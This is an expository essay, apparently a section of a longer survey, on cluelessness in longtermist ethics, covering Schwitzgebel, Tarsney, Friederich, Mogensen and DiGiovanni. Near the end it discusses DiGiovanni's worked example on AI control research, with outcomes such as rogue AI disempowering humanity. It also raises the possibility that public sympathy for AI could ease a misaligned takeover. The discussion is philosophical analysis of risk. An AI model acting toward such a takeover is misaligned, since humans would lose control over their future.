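Schwitzgebel illustrates cluelessness by inventing arguments that disasters would be good for the very long run, to show how easy such arguments are to make. Suppose humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years and damage the planet in the process. Suppose also that a year of life on Earth is worth 100 units with humans, 1 unit without them, and half a unit without them on a damaged planet. If we destroy ourselves in 10,000 years, the next billion years are worth about 500 million units. If we die out peacefully now, they are worth a billion, because dolphins and other animals would still have an undamaged planet.

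His other story contains an argument for nuclear war. The war would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it would frighten any survivors into reducing extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% a century. Overall, the war would raise the chance that humanity lasts another 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%.

Schwitzgebel doesn't endorse either conclusion. He thinks longtermists' own stories about the next billion years are no more plausible, and that we have no good way to evaluate any of them. He also sees that ordinary doubt isn't enough for his purpose, because even credences of 50.1% and 49.9% would strongly favour one act when trillions of lives are at stake. So he suggests that we should be equally confident of a benefit of any given size and a harm of the same size, or that expected value is the wrong tool here.

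Exact balance is hard to defend. In the nuclear story, for instance, the advantage disappears if the survivors cut the risk only to 1.95% a century. We can also have specific reasons to doubt that fear would last for a hundred centuries. Schwitzgebel suggests in a note that his two stories may be cases of Greaves's complex cluelessness. If they are, the far-future effects don't shrink to zero, but we can't tell whether they are good or bad overall.

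In his second finite argument, from negligibility, Schwitzgebel grants that we can guess the direction of an act's long-term effects. Suppose that an act's intended benefit has a 50% chance of disappearing in each century. The chance that it lasts a billion years is then 1 in 2 to the power of ten million. He had earlier applied similar reasoning to humanity's survival. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a blog post that disputes that reasoning, quotes his claim that humanity can't survive a 1% risk per century for a million years. At that rate, the chance of surviving that long is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

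These calculations assume that we know the rate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 1% per century and a 10% chance that it will soon fall to 1% per million years. They should then give humanity about a 9.9% chance of surviving a million years, almost all of it from the second possibility. As Tarsney observes, when we are unsure how fast effects fade, the slowest rate we think possible comes to dominate our expectations about distant times.

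Schwitzgebel grants a 1% chance that surviving the next 10,000 years would nearly eliminate existential risk and lock in good values. He then gives the good effects a 1% chance of washing out in each million years after that, which leaves a 0.004% chance that they last a billion years. Multiplying by the initial 1% gives about 4 in 10 million, which is still far from negligible if 10²⁴ lives depend on it.

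Schwitzgebel must therefore also argue that one person's act is very unlikely to make the difference. A vote in an election with ten million voters has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. He thinks our confidence that an act today will add a trillion lives after a billion years should be many orders of magnitude lower, because so many people with their own plans will live in between. If success required twelve independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance, its probability would be one in a trillion. He supposes that success might require a thousand such events, and calls even that optimistic. The thousand is a guess, but if it is right, the expected benefit is negligible for any future anyone has proposed.

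His conclusion applies only to very remote effects. He thinks that nuclear war would plausibly be bad for the next thousand years, and that AI risk and climate change deserve attention for their possible effects over several centuries. He says we should give no weight to the future beyond some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but he doesn't know where that point is.

### Tarsney's model

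In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney explicitly accounts for how quickly effects fade when he compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes, which could save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, or 10,000 quality-adjusted life years at 30 per life. The other is to try to prevent an existential catastrophe, for example by supporting research on pandemics.

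The second option aims to raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, when the far future begins by Tarsney's definition. To estimate the increase, p, he assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving those thousand years by at least 1% if everyone worked on nothing else. People will work about 10¹⁶ hours in that time, and $1 million pays for 20,000 of them, or two trillionths of the total. Two trillionths of 1% gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this far too pessimistic, and notes that another researcher's figures imply 10⁻⁷, but he wants assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism.

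Later events can cancel the difference that the money makes. Another catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the programme helped to save. Alternatively, if humanity has died out, a new intelligent species may evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If cancelling events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Let v(t) be how much better year t is with a civilisation than without one. The expected value of the programme is then

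**p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt**

The integral adds up the value of every future year, weighting each year by the probability that the programme's effect lasts until then.

Tarsney models v(t) in two ways. In the steady-state version, humanity never leaves the solar system and produces 6 billion life years of value each year, about as much as today, for up to 500 million years. In the growth version, people also spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once they leave the Milky Way. The table gives the value of the existential-risk programme as a multiple of the value of public health.

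| Average time between cancelling events | r per year | Steady state | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

In the growth version, the programme beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. In the steady-state version, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. But that demanding threshold depends on Tarsney's very low p. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supports a hundred times as much value as today, r need only be below about 0.006.

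The growth version is very sensitive to r because a lower rate gives people time to reach more stars and more years to enjoy them. Over part of the range, dividing r by ten multiplies the programme's value by ten thousand. But r is also the hardest number to estimate. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 0.01, but can't rule out a value as low as 10⁻²⁰. He notes that published estimates of near-term existential risk generally imply a rate of at least 0.0001 a year. If the long-run rate stayed at that level, the programme would be only about three times as good as public health, even with space settlement.

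For someone who maximises expected value, uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism. Tarsney thinks we should assign a probability of at least one in a thousand to space settlement and, if it happens, at least one in a thousand to r being one in a million or less. Those probabilities are enough to make the programme 47 times as good as public health. If we also assign a one-in-a-million probability to civilisations that capture most of a star's energy and use it to run 10²⁵ happy simulated minds, the figure rises to about 160 billion.

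Tarsney is uneasy about relying on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs. Even in the first calculation, the chance that the $1 million makes a difference and that both favourable assumptions hold is about 2 in 10²⁰. He calls such reasoning "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager, and leaves open whether we should follow expected value when the probabilities are this small. People also disagree widely about the probabilities. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of the energy-capturing civilisations, or of travel at 80% of the speed of light, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident. Someone who accepts p = 10⁻⁷ and thinks the favourable assumptions more likely than not would rely much less on remote possibilities. Overall, Tarsney considers fading a serious problem for longtermism but not a fatal one.

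Tarsney expects r, the rate of events that cancel an intervention's effect, to be higher for constitutional reforms or changes in moral values than for preventing extinction, because such changes may be easy to reverse and might have come about later anyway. If cancelling events come every 100,000 years, 99% of the expected benefit in the growth version of his model arrives within about a million years. He thinks there is some reason to be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions, which is compatible with Schwitzgebel's view.

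### Adding backfire to the model

Tarsney assumes that the dispute is not mainly about harmful side effects, and he takes p to be positive. His estimate of p starts with humanity raising its chance of survival by 1%, so he already assumes that the effort helps. The model can also represent backfire if p is defined as the chance that the programme succeeds minus the chance that it does equal harm.

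If a civilisation is worth a constant v every year with no final date, the integral is v/r, and the programme's expected value is pv/r. Suppose, using invented numbers, that v is 10¹⁰ life years and r is 0.001, so that effects last a thousand years on average. Then v/r is 10¹³ life years, and the programme matches the 10,000 life years from public health when p is one in a billion. The next table adds a chance of equal harm and varies how long effects last.

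| Chance of success (in a billion) | Chance of equal harm (in a billion) | Life years if r = 0.001 | Life years if r = 0.0001 | Life years if r = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | +20,000 | +200,000 | +2 million |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | +5,000 | +50,000 | +500,000 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | −10,000 | −100,000 | −1 million |

The rate of fading, r, changes the size of the result but never its sign. At the highest rate, the programme is twice as good as public health if it has no chance of causing harm. With a 1.5-in-a-billion chance of harm, it is still positive but only half as good as public health, although it would be better than public health if its effects lasted ten times longer. With a 3-in-a-billion chance, it is harmful at every rate, and slower fading makes it worse.

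This holds when the good and bad effects fade at the same rate. But a side effect on something other than the programme's target may last a different length of time. Suppose the chance of success is 2 in a billion and the chance of harm is 1 in a billion, but the harm lasts 3,000 years on average while the benefit lasts 1,000. The programme then gains 20,000 expected life years and loses 30,000. We would need to know which effect lasts longer, as well as which is more likely, to tell whether the programme does more good than harm.

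If effects fade quickly, donors to near-term charities would have an easier choice. Greaves worried that the unknown later effects of bed nets might outweigh the lives they save, but those effects matter little if they soon shrink to almost nothing. Thorstad welcomes this possibility, because we could then be confident about ordinary decisions while knowing very little about the distant future.

The donor can't count on unknown harms fading if she gives weight to a small chance that effects last for millions of years, as Tarsney's calculation does. That chance increases the expected size of those harms as much as that of the intended benefits. If the $1 million programme in his model lowered the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ instead of raising it, the same credences that made it 47 times as good as public health would give an expected loss of about 470,000 life years.

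## The case that aiming at the far future invites backfire

In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) argues that serious attempts to improve the distant future are prone to backfire. He is responding in part to Greaves's advice about complex cluelessness, which is having reasons to expect both good and bad remote effects and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves advised donors troubled by this problem to choose interventions for their long-run effects from the start. Friederich thinks donors who follow this advice will face the same problem again, sometimes in a worse form.

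### Sensitive and insensitive causes

A cause is sensitive if it would not have produced its effect in slightly different circumstances, and insensitive if it would have done so in a wide range of them. The difference is a matter of degree. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) developed this distinction from an idea of David Lewis's. Pressing a light switch is an insensitive cause of the light coming on, because it works whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room, although it does need electricity and an intact bulb.

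Friederich illustrates a sensitive cause with the woman who helps an old lady across the road. Suppose her delay leads to the birth of a boy called Max. He also wouldn't exist if any of countless other people had moved a little differently that day. Friederich thinks that singling out her help as "the" cause of Max is arbitrary, and that we can ignore such effects when we judge what she did.

Planning requires insensitive causes, meaning causes that would still produce their effects if the surrounding details were different. We can't act directly on the world a hundred years from now, so we have to change something today and rely on a chain of effects. If that chain holds only when thousands of details turn out a particular way, nobody can plan around it. Friederich finds it hard to name anything a medieval peasant could have changed to improve, even slightly, the expected wellbeing of people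 many centuries later.

People today may be able to start such chains, but side effects can be insensitive too. An act may reliably promote an outcome through one chain and reliably work against it through another. We can assume that the accidents that led to Max cancel out, but we can't assume the same of these effects.

### Research on cooling the planet

Friederich's main example is research on solar geoengineering, which would limit global warming by deflecting some of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The research is supposed to help in six steps:

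1. Scientists learn more about whether the technology is feasible.
2. Policy makers hear that it is an option.
3. They draw up concrete plans for using it.
4. Someone carries out the plans by injecting aerosols (fine particles) into the stratosphere.
5. The particles deflect some sunlight.
6. Temperatures end up lower than they would otherwise have been.

The research could also lead policy makers to try less hard to cut emissions now because they believe they can cool the planet later, and this could increase warming overall. The particles would alter rainfall as well as temperature. Friederich thinks these effects may occur across a wide range of circumstances, and that their combined impact on people and ecosystems is extremely difficult to estimate.

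Emissions can rise as soon as policy makers take the idea seriously, at step 2, whereas the cooling needs all six steps. Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that policy makers take the research seriously. If they do, weaker emission cuts add 0.08 °C of warming, and there is a 20% chance that someone uses the technology, which lowers temperatures by 0.5 °C.

| What happens | Probability | Change in temperature |
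|---|---|---|
| Policy makers ignore the research | 50% | none |
| They take it seriously, but nobody uses the technology | 40% | +0.08 °C |
| They take it seriously, and someone uses it | 10% | −0.42 °C |

The research is four times as likely to add to warming as to reduce it, but its average effect is a cooling of 0.01 °C. If weaker emission cuts added 0.12 °C instead of 0.08 °C, the average effect would be a warming of 0.01 °C. The average switches from cooling to warming when weaker cuts add more than 0.1 °C, before counting any effect on rainfall. To know whether the research helps on average, a donor would have to predict how governments will respond to a technology that doesn't yet exist, and estimate the resulting warming to within a few hundredths of a degree.

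Small-scale trials might not help much. Friederich points out that even limited trials could weaken the resolve to phase out emissions, so a trial might do some of the harm researchers wanted to measure.

### Other precautions that may add to the danger

Friederich gives several shorter examples. Countries that reduce their nuclear stockpiles may also reduce their ability to retaliate, which makes a first strike more tempting to an enemy. Scientists who enhance pathogens to prepare for pandemics may cause an outbreak through a laboratory accident, or produce knowledge that helps someone make a weapon. He sees a similar danger in trying to make AI safer by building it first. Even warning people about a neglected risk may show someone malicious how to do great harm.

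He also discusses generating electricity from sun and wind instead of fossil fuels, a policy that sounds harmless. A government has to choose how to do this. Subsidies for a few favoured technologies may be popular and cut emissions quickly, but if they exclude nuclear power and carbon capture, they may make the remaining emissions very costly to eliminate.

Friederich infers from such cases that work on existential risk usually acts through several paths that are each reliable but whose combined result is unpredictable. He allows that there may be "no regrets" actions, which reduce a risk without this difficulty, but says it is surprisingly hard to think of promising ones.

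Friederich picked his examples to illustrate backfire, so they don't show how common it is. In each one, the harm comes about because other people respond to the intervention or misuse it, or because the work itself is hazardous. The Spaceguard Survey seems to avoid most of these problems. Finding an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous, and the search seems unlikely to have made governments neglect a more important precaution. A deflection system would be riskier, because people who could push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. So his argument is strongest against programmes that try to change what governments, companies and armies do, which include most work on the risks that longtermists consider largest.

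### Why it is easier to check bed nets

Greaves worried that saving children from malaria might do harm in the long run. Friederich replies by separating the ways this could happen. One is that a larger population could lead to ecological collapse, as pessimists such as William Vogt and Paul Ehrlich feared in the mid-twentieth century. Since then, life expectancy has risen, child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen, and catastrophes on the predicted scale have not occurred. Friederich gives much of the credit to better farming technology. A donor can use these decades of evidence to judge the risk of collapse.

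A charity might also do damage in the places where it works. If the damage is systematic, researchers can look for it. Friederich cites *Against Malaria Foundation* (2021), a report in which the charity evaluator GiveWell considers four side effects.

- Mosquitoes have been adapting to the insecticide. GiveWell's "very rough best guess" is that this makes nets about a third less effective across sub-Saharan Africa, and it lowers its estimate of the charity's impact accordingly.
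- Free nets may distort local markets. GiveWell thinks their benefits probably outweigh this, but leaves it out of its calculations.
- An unfair distribution might cause trouble in a community. GiveWell thinks the charity assesses households' needs fairly well, but is not sure that it finds every village.
- Distributing nets takes health workers away from other duties. GiveWell guesses that this is a good use of their time, since the work takes only a few days in each area, but it had not investigated what the staff in Ghana would otherwise have done.

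According to Friederich, GiveWell concludes that none of these effects is likely to outweigh the benefits, but GiveWell's report is less firm than that. The figure of a third, for example, measures how much resistance weakens the nets, not how much the charity's own nets add to resistance. Researchers could still fill these gaps by ordinary means, such as testing mosquitoes and asking health workers what work they had to put off.

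GiveWell even had some evidence of what happens without the charity, from five cases in which the Against Malaria Foundation discussed paying for a bed net distribution and then didn't. In most of them other funders eventually stepped in, but usually after a gap of at least six months. One gap lasted 18 months and another about three years.

A donor who wants to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has no such cases to examine. She may be able to test some links in the causal chain, such as whether people who learn about geoengineering become less willing to pay for emission cuts. But such tests don't measure the final outcome, and by the time anyone could see that the programme had backfired, it might be too late to do anything about it.

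Friederich's defence of bed nets is limited because the evidence against Vogt and Ehrlich covers less than a century, while Greaves was asking about all of later history. The effect of child survival on population is fairly insensitive, and nobody can observe what it will do to the risk of extinction five hundred years from now. A donor who gives such distant effects full weight is therefore still uncertain about bed nets. If she thinks these effects fade, or that we should judge charities by what we can check, bed nets have an advantage, because GiveWell can test most of what she cares about.

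### The other heavy tail

Friederich asks whether interventions backfire, while Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, consider how much harm they might do. They begin with an assumption behind effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of improving the world. This assumption, which they call the heavy tail hypothesis, implies that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a large part of all the good that altruists achieve. If the best charity were only 3% better than the average one, donors would have little reason to search for it.

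Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for believing in a heavy tail of benefit also support a heavy tail of harm. If so, the worst interventions are far more damaging than ordinary failures, and a few of them can outweigh many successes. Suppose that 98 out of 100 programmes save 10 lives each, one saves 10,000 and one causes 12,000 deaths. Although 99 of the programmes do good, the full set causes 1,020 more deaths than it prevents. A donor who examined 20 of them at random would have an 80% chance of missing the harmful one. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore reject MacAskill's earlier suggestion that we can estimate the value of a type of intervention from its best example.

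One argument is that an intervention's effect is often the product of many separate factors. For bed nets, these include the number of nets, the share of people who sleep under them and the reduction in deaths among those who do. Multiplying many such factors tends to produce a few enormous results. These results can be harmful only if at least one factor can be negative, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. A programme's effect on the risk of war is such a factor, since the programme could raise or lower that risk. If the programme is also large and its effects last, the possible harm grows along with the possible benefit.

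Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that altruists may crowd out more competent ones. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of achieving an important goal, but taking on the project deters a better team that would have had a 40% chance. If the better team would certainly have come forward, the first team has lowered the chance of success from 40% to 30%. If there was only a 50% chance that the better team would have come forward, the first team has raised the chance of success from 20% to 30%. The first team improves the odds only if the chance of the better team coming forward was below 75%.

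Crowding out does harm only when the people who stay away would have done better. For bed nets, GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* puts the chance that other funders would replace GiveWell's money at 20% to 60%. If they would have bought the same nets just as quickly, GiveWell's money achieves less than it appears to, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who get nets. A team working on an unfamiliar risk can't easily estimate who else would have worked on it or how well they would have done.

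If there is a heavy tail of harm, some of the best opportunities may be to stop other people's disastrous projects. Kokotajlo and Oprea say that this may sometimes do more good than starting a new charity or giving to the most effective existing ones. But the effects of stopping a project are also uncertain, and someone who wrongly stopped a good project would do as much harm as the project would have done good.

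### From possible harm to likely harm

Harm can be less likely than benefit even when the list of possible harms is long. If a programme could backfire in ten ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance that any of them occurs is at most 10%. If the programme also had a 30% chance of doing an equal amount of good, it would still be well worth funding. Friederich names mechanisms but doesn't estimate how probable or powerful they are, and a mechanism may also have the opposite effect. For example, the news that scientists are seriously considering spraying particles into the stratosphere might alarm people into cutting emissions faster.

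People who design an intervention can sometimes avoid a harm once they know about it. Arms negotiators who worry about a first strike could first cut the weapons least likely to survive one, which would preserve each side's ability to retaliate. Someone who wants to prepare for pandemics can fund stronger health systems instead of research that enhances pathogens. These alternatives may have drawbacks that nobody has noticed, but the known dangers of one programme are not evidence against every other programme with the same goal.

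The examples do make it unreasonable to assume that good intentions will lead to good results. A donor who was 95% sure that her programme would reduce a risk might be only 60% sure after working through its side effects. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, that drop in confidence removes nearly four-fifths of the expected gain.

Friederich doesn't conclude that long-term programmes do more harm than good. He accepts that someone may tentatively expect one option to be better while finding the reasons hard to weigh. He also thinks that a focus on the long term is at least defensible if our time is exceptional, either because the risk of extinction is much higher than it used to be or because powerful technology may soon lock in the values that govern civilisation. He doesn't try to settle whether either is true. If one is, there may be excellent opportunities to do good,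 including some that no earlier generation had, but people also have more power to do lasting damage.

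## The case that the sign of long-run effects cannot be known

Friederich allows that a donor may tentatively expect one programme to do more good than another, even if she finds the reasons hard to weigh. Andreas Mogensen and Anthony DiGiovanni doubt that the evidence supports even a tentative expectation. Mogensen, a philosopher, argues that someone who wants only to do the most good needn't prefer protecting children from malaria over granting wishes to sick children. DiGiovanni goes further and argues that such a person has no grounds for ranking any act above any other.

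### Sets of probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they are not. A donor who wonders whether bed nets will make the world's population larger or smaller in 2300 faces uncertainty. Her evidence is too thin to justify any particular odds, so she has no grounds for putting the chance of a larger population at 43% rather than 57%.

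When evidence is unsettled, Greaves uses imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, each compatible with what that person knows. The set is like a committee whose members have all read the same studies but arrived at different probabilities. If their probabilities for a larger population range from 30% to 70%, the person's credence is that whole range.

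Each function in the set gives its own expected value for an act, so the donor can no longer simply choose the act with the highest expected value. One alternative is the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some other act has higher expected value under every function in the set. If the donor's credence that a programme will lower extinction risk rather than raise it runs from 45% to 60%, as in the earlier illustration, funding it has higher expected value than doing nothing under some functions and lower under others, so both are permissible.

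*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019), a working paper published in a journal in 2021, compares this rule with its rivals. An example with invented figures shows how they differ. Suppose the set contains two functions and the donor has three options.

| Option | Expected value under the first function | Expected value under the second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

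The maximality rule permits all three, because no option loses to the same rival under both functions. The liberal rule permits an option only if it comes first under at least one function, which excludes C. A third rule, called Γ-maxmin, requires the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is C.

Mogensen objects that Γ-maxmin makes people act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct, and he doubts that rationality requires such pessimism. He objects to the liberal rule partly because it forbids a common form of ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds. Greaves and MacAskill think that preference is irrational, so they would not count this against the rule.

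The maximality rule also has a drawback, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 20% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $15 if it stays dry and costs her $10 if it rains. He then offers a second bet that pays $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it stays dry. Taking both would guarantee her $5, but each bet on its own has an expected value between −$5 and $10, so the rule lets her decline the first and then the second. Mogensen knows of no rule that does better overall. He argues only that we can't rule out the maximality rule, and so shouldn't draw conclusions that conflict with it.

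### Bed nets and wishes

The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. In 2013 a boy called Miles Scott, who had just finished treatment for leukaemia, spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick while thousands of people cheered. An average wish costs about $7,500. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, cost about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that someone who wants to do the most good will pay for the nets, since saving a life is better than granting a wish.

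Mogensen replies that this comparison covers only a tiny part of the difference between the two donations. He accepts the longtermist premise that nearly all of the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible long-run effects, and uses it to argue against the ranking. Nick Bostrom estimated that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies 10¹⁶ expected future lives. On that estimate, a donation that saves one child but raises extinction risk by one part in 10¹⁶ does no good on balance.

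Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out a change of that size in either direction. Greaves noted that bed nets have uncertain effects on population. Mogensen adds that studies disagree about whether smaller families fully offset the lives saved, and that a larger population could speed up invention as well as strain the environment. Either effect could change the risk of extinction. Mogensen thinks a reasonable person's set of probability functions will therefore include one on which donating to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. By the maximality rule, she then needn't prefer either charity.

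Adding more charities to the choice complicates this. If Make-A-Wish does better than nets under a function because nets are expected to cause harmful population growth, then a family planning charity should do better still under that function. Make-A-Wish might not come first under any function, in which case the liberal rule would forbid it, whereas the maximality rule would forbid it only if a single alternative beat it under every function.

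The argument works only if the donor's credences should be spread widely enough, which Mogensen admits he can't prove. He appeals to intuition, and points out that no one has a satisfactory theory of how imprecise credences should depend on evidence. He rejects the tempting theory that they should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, because of an example from James Joyce. Someone draws a coin from an urn, and all you know is that for every coin in the urn biased towards one side, there is another equally biased towards the other. The coin might have any bias, but your credence that it will land heads should be exactly 50%. Not knowing the chances therefore isn't enough to justify imprecise credences. The evidence must also lack the balance that the urn has, as Greaves thinks it does when the reasons for and against a donation concern quite different mechanisms.

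Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct. But he can't find a decision theory that supports them while giving weight to long-run effects and accounting for how little we know. He expects programmes aimed at the far future to have the same problem, because there is so little evidence that they work.

### DiGiovanni's three premises

Mogensen's donor knows what she is uncertain about. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from possibilities that nobody has conceived of, or that people have conceived of only in outline, and calls both problems unawareness. For example, someone who has never heard of misaligned AI can't give it a probability, and even someone who has heard of it can picture only a few of the very different futures that the phrase covers.

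In 2026 he restated his argument as three premises, which concern anyone who ranks acts by their total consequences for everyone.

- Normative premise: to justify preferring one act to another on these grounds, it isn't enough that the act seems good by some rule of thumb. We need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
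- Conceptual premise: if we understand the possible consequences too coarsely, we have no reason to expect that this idealised self would rank the act higher, lower or equal.
- Empirical premise: our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that concern for the impartial good never justifies preferring one act to another. The premises are independent, so critics can reject either one. Those who think a best guess is good enough reject the conceptual premise, and those who think we know enough about asteroids reject the empirical one.

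Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, report that an essay contest for critiques of the argument drew 76 entries in August 2026. Elliott Thornley won first prize, but the judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three had helped to develop the arguments being criticized, so their verdict is weak evidence that the critics are wrong.

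### Expected value with gaps in the list

DiGiovanni needs a way to compare acts that doesn't assume a complete list of outcomes. He proposes one with four steps.

1. List the broad possibilities you have thought of, and add a catch-all for everything else. A short list might contain a takeover by misaligned AI, a takeover by AI aligned with fairly benevolent humans, and a takeover by AI aligned with fairly malevolent ones.
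2. Divide each possibility into more specific versions. A misaligned AI might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave 1% of it to humans.
3. Give each version a value, and use a set of probability distributions over the versions. One distribution might put 80% on paperclips and 20% on the AI that leaves humans a share, while another reverses the figures.
4. Calculate the act's expected value under each distribution. The result is a set of expected values instead of a single number.

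For example, if the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, a takeover by misaligned AI has an expected value of 0.2 on one distribution and 0.8 on the other. One act is better than another only if it has higher expected value on every distribution. The maximality rule uses the same test, but here it is applied to a list acknowledged to be incomplete.

Greaves and MacAskill also recommended a catch-all, but didn't explain how to give it a value. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence hardly constrains that value. A natural method is to assume that the possibilities we haven't found resemble those we have. This works only if we find good and bad possibilities at the same rate, which he doubts for several reasons. People who like to act may more easily think of ways their plans could help, while people who fear blame may more easily think of ways their plans could do harm. What people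 notice also depends on their interests, friends and what they happen to read.

For example, suppose a donor has thought of eight ways a programme could help and two ways it could do harm, all equally important. If people notice half of each kind, she has missed another eight ways to help and two ways to harm, so the balance is what it seemed. But if people notice 80% of the ways to help and only 20% of the ways to harm, she has missed two ways to help and eight ways to harm, and the full list has ten of each. If people instead notice harms more readily than benefits, the programme is better than it looked. DiGiovanni argues that we don't know the direction or the strength of this bias.

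He applies this to campaigns for the welfare of digital minds. A campaigner may learn that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. She should take account of that danger, but its discovery is also evidence about dangers she hasn't found yet. To weigh that evidence, she would need to know how likely she was to notice this danger if there were many others like it, and how likely if there were few.

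Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't remove the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether sentience is hard to identify or whether AI systems cooperate with people who treat them well, already produce 1,024 categories. Each category still contains futures in which the campaign helps and futures in which it does harm, along with details nobody has thought of.

### Four outcomes of work on AI control

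DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, technical safety research that tries to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals conflict with ours. He supposes that this work matters mainly because it changes which lasting state the world enters, and he considers four outcomes. In three of them, a civilisation from Earth permanently adopts one set of values and then settles space. The values are those of rogue AI systems that have disempowered humanity, of relatively benevolent humans, or of relatively malevolent humans. The fourth outcome is everything else, including the destruction of civilisation and the settlement of space by aliens.

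These are the ranges he considers reasonable for the work's effect on each outcome's probability and for the outcome's value.

| Outcome | Change in its probability | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 to +0.010 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.010 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

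He then picks three pairs of cases from these ranges. Each cell in the next table is a change in probability multiplied by a value.

| Case | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent humans do very well | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 2.0 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
| Benevolent humans do poorly | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 0.2 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
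| The work makes rogue AI less likely | −0.005 × 0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| The work makes rogue AI more likely | +0.005 × 0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| Benevolent humans replace rogue AI | −0.002 × 0.1 | +0.002 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| Other outcomes mostly replace rogue AI | −0.002 × 0.1 | +0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | +0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

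In the first pair, the work has the same effects in both cases. The total changes from positive to negative because a future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, which is less than the 0.7 of a future under rogue AI. DiGiovanni thinks this is possible because humans might be less cooperative than AI systems, or less willing to rethink their values before locking them in permanently.

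In the second pair, rogue AI becomes less likely in one case and more likely in the other, where control research perhaps makes AI companies complacent. Rogue AI is worth 0 here, so making it more likely lowers the expected value only by taking 0.010 of probability away from other outcomes worth 0.5.

In the last pair of cases, the work cuts the chance of rogue AI by the same amount, but in the second case it has the side effect of shifting most of that probability to outcomes worse than rogue AI.

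DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, and he thinks this supports his conclusion. If someone objects that the ranges are arbitrary, he answers that choosing a single number from within them would be more arbitrary. That is a fair reply to a critic who wants to average the six totals or pick the most appealing row, but it is weaker against one who thinks the ranges are too wide, because a wide enough range will include both positive and negative values whatever the evidence. DiGiovanni thinks the two problems with unawareness justify wide ranges until someone gives reasons to narrow them.

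DiGiovanni answers Greaves and MacAskill on the same grounds. He thinks their claim that AI spending saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 on every reasonable probability function greatly understates how easily such spending could backfire. He thinks reasonable people can also expect a loss. Their point that the work is more likely to succeed than to make things worse doesn't help much, because in the last pair of cases the work succeeds both times in making rogue AI less likely but does harm in one of them.

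### What suspending judgement means

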